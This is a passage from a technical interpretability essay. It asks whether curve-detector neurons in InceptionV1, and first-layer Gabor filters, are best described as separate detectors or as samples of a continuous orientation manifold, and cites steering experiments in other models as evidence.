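The higher modes in the curve block are hundreds of times stronger than those from noise, and the network's own response contains an even larger share of them, so they clearly come from the network. But almost any smooth response to orientation would pass the comparison with noise, because the noise was independent at each of 1,800 angles, which spread its strength thinly over about 900 modes.

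A set of separate detectors would also pass this test. Suppose each neuron responds to orientation with a bell-shaped curve that has a standard deviation of 20 degrees. The share of mode ω is then proportional to exp(−ω²σ²), with σ in radians, regardless of the number of neurons or the spacing between them. The first four modes receive 43, 30, 16 and 7 percent, close to the 43.6, 25.9, 16.8 and 7.4 percent that Fel and colleagues measured in the network. The higher modes are therefore what one would expect from a family of fairly narrow detectors, and they are compatible with either separate units or one continuous manifold.

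### Do later layers use the manifold or the neurons?

A unit in a later layer computes a weighted sum of the curve neurons' outputs, so it literally uses neurons. But if the weights change smoothly with the neurons' preferred orientations, the sum also changes smoothly with position on the manifold. Describing the unit as using neurons then predicts nearly the same behaviour as describing it as using the manifold. The rotating weights that Olah's team found in the curve circuits fit both descriptions.

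An intervention could distinguish between them. One could move the activations along the manifold to an orientation between the preferred orientations of two neurons, and check whether the circle and spiral detectors in mixed4a respond as they do to a real curve at that orientation. One could then change a single neuron's activation by the same amount, which moves the activations off the manifold, and compare the effects. If later layers depend only on the position along the manifold, the second change should have a much smaller effect.

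Fel and colleagues describe their analysis before the image generator experiments, including their work on curves, as purely statistical. In the generator, SDXL, they changed the coordinates of a block for pretzels and obtained different pretzels. This shows that a block can affect what a model does, but the experiment used a different network and a different feature from the curve analysis.

Language models provide more evidence of this kind. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations in models doing modular addition, and moving the activations along the circle changed the answers predictably. Bhalla and colleagues moved Llama's activations from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday, and its next-word probabilities changed smoothly. Later layers can therefore use positions along a manifold,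 although nobody has shown this for the curves in InceptionV1.

The choice between discrete features and geometry may also be one of convenience. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) studied how a language model tracks the length of a line of text, and described the same computation both ways. They argue, as quoted in *The future of interpretability is geometric*, that discrete features impose a "complexity tax" by breaking the model into many small pieces. The added complexity is modest for the ten curve neurons, which form a single family, but would be much greater for thousands of SAE features without labelled families.

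### The same question in the first layer

Gabor filters also cover orientation in steps, and one can ask whether they are separate edge detectors or samples from a continuous family. The five-by-five odd filter from the first section gave 65 percent of its maximum response to an edge at 45 degrees and zero at 90 degrees. Reversing the edge reverses the sign of the weighted sum, which excludes the even modes. If one ignores the fifth mode and above, the response before the ReLU is

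0.96 cos θ + 0.04 cos 3θ

Almost all of this is the first mode, so a vertical and a horizontal filter can be combined to closely approximate a filter at any other orientation, as with the Gaussian derivatives in the previous section. Even with ReLUs, a later layer can combine them if both filters have their reciprocal partners. Such a first layer would contain four filters but provide information about edges at every angle, so there would be no single answer to how many orientations it detects.

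For longer filters with an aspect ratio of 0.5, the response at 45 degrees falls to 47 percent, and the formula becomes 0.83 cos θ + 0.17 cos 3θ. Because the third mode is larger, two filters no longer suffice. A layer with narrowly tuned filters needs more of them to cover all orientations, as the curve family does.

In the first layer, the division into units can't be an artefact of an SAE, because the separate filters are visible in the weights. Their particular orientations and phases may still be partly accidental. Li and colleagues found that small groups of filters matched between networks more reliably than single filters did, as one would expect if training determines the range of orientations and phases to cover but only partly determines how the filters divide it. Each filter can still be described just as accurately, whether or not it belongs to a continuous family.
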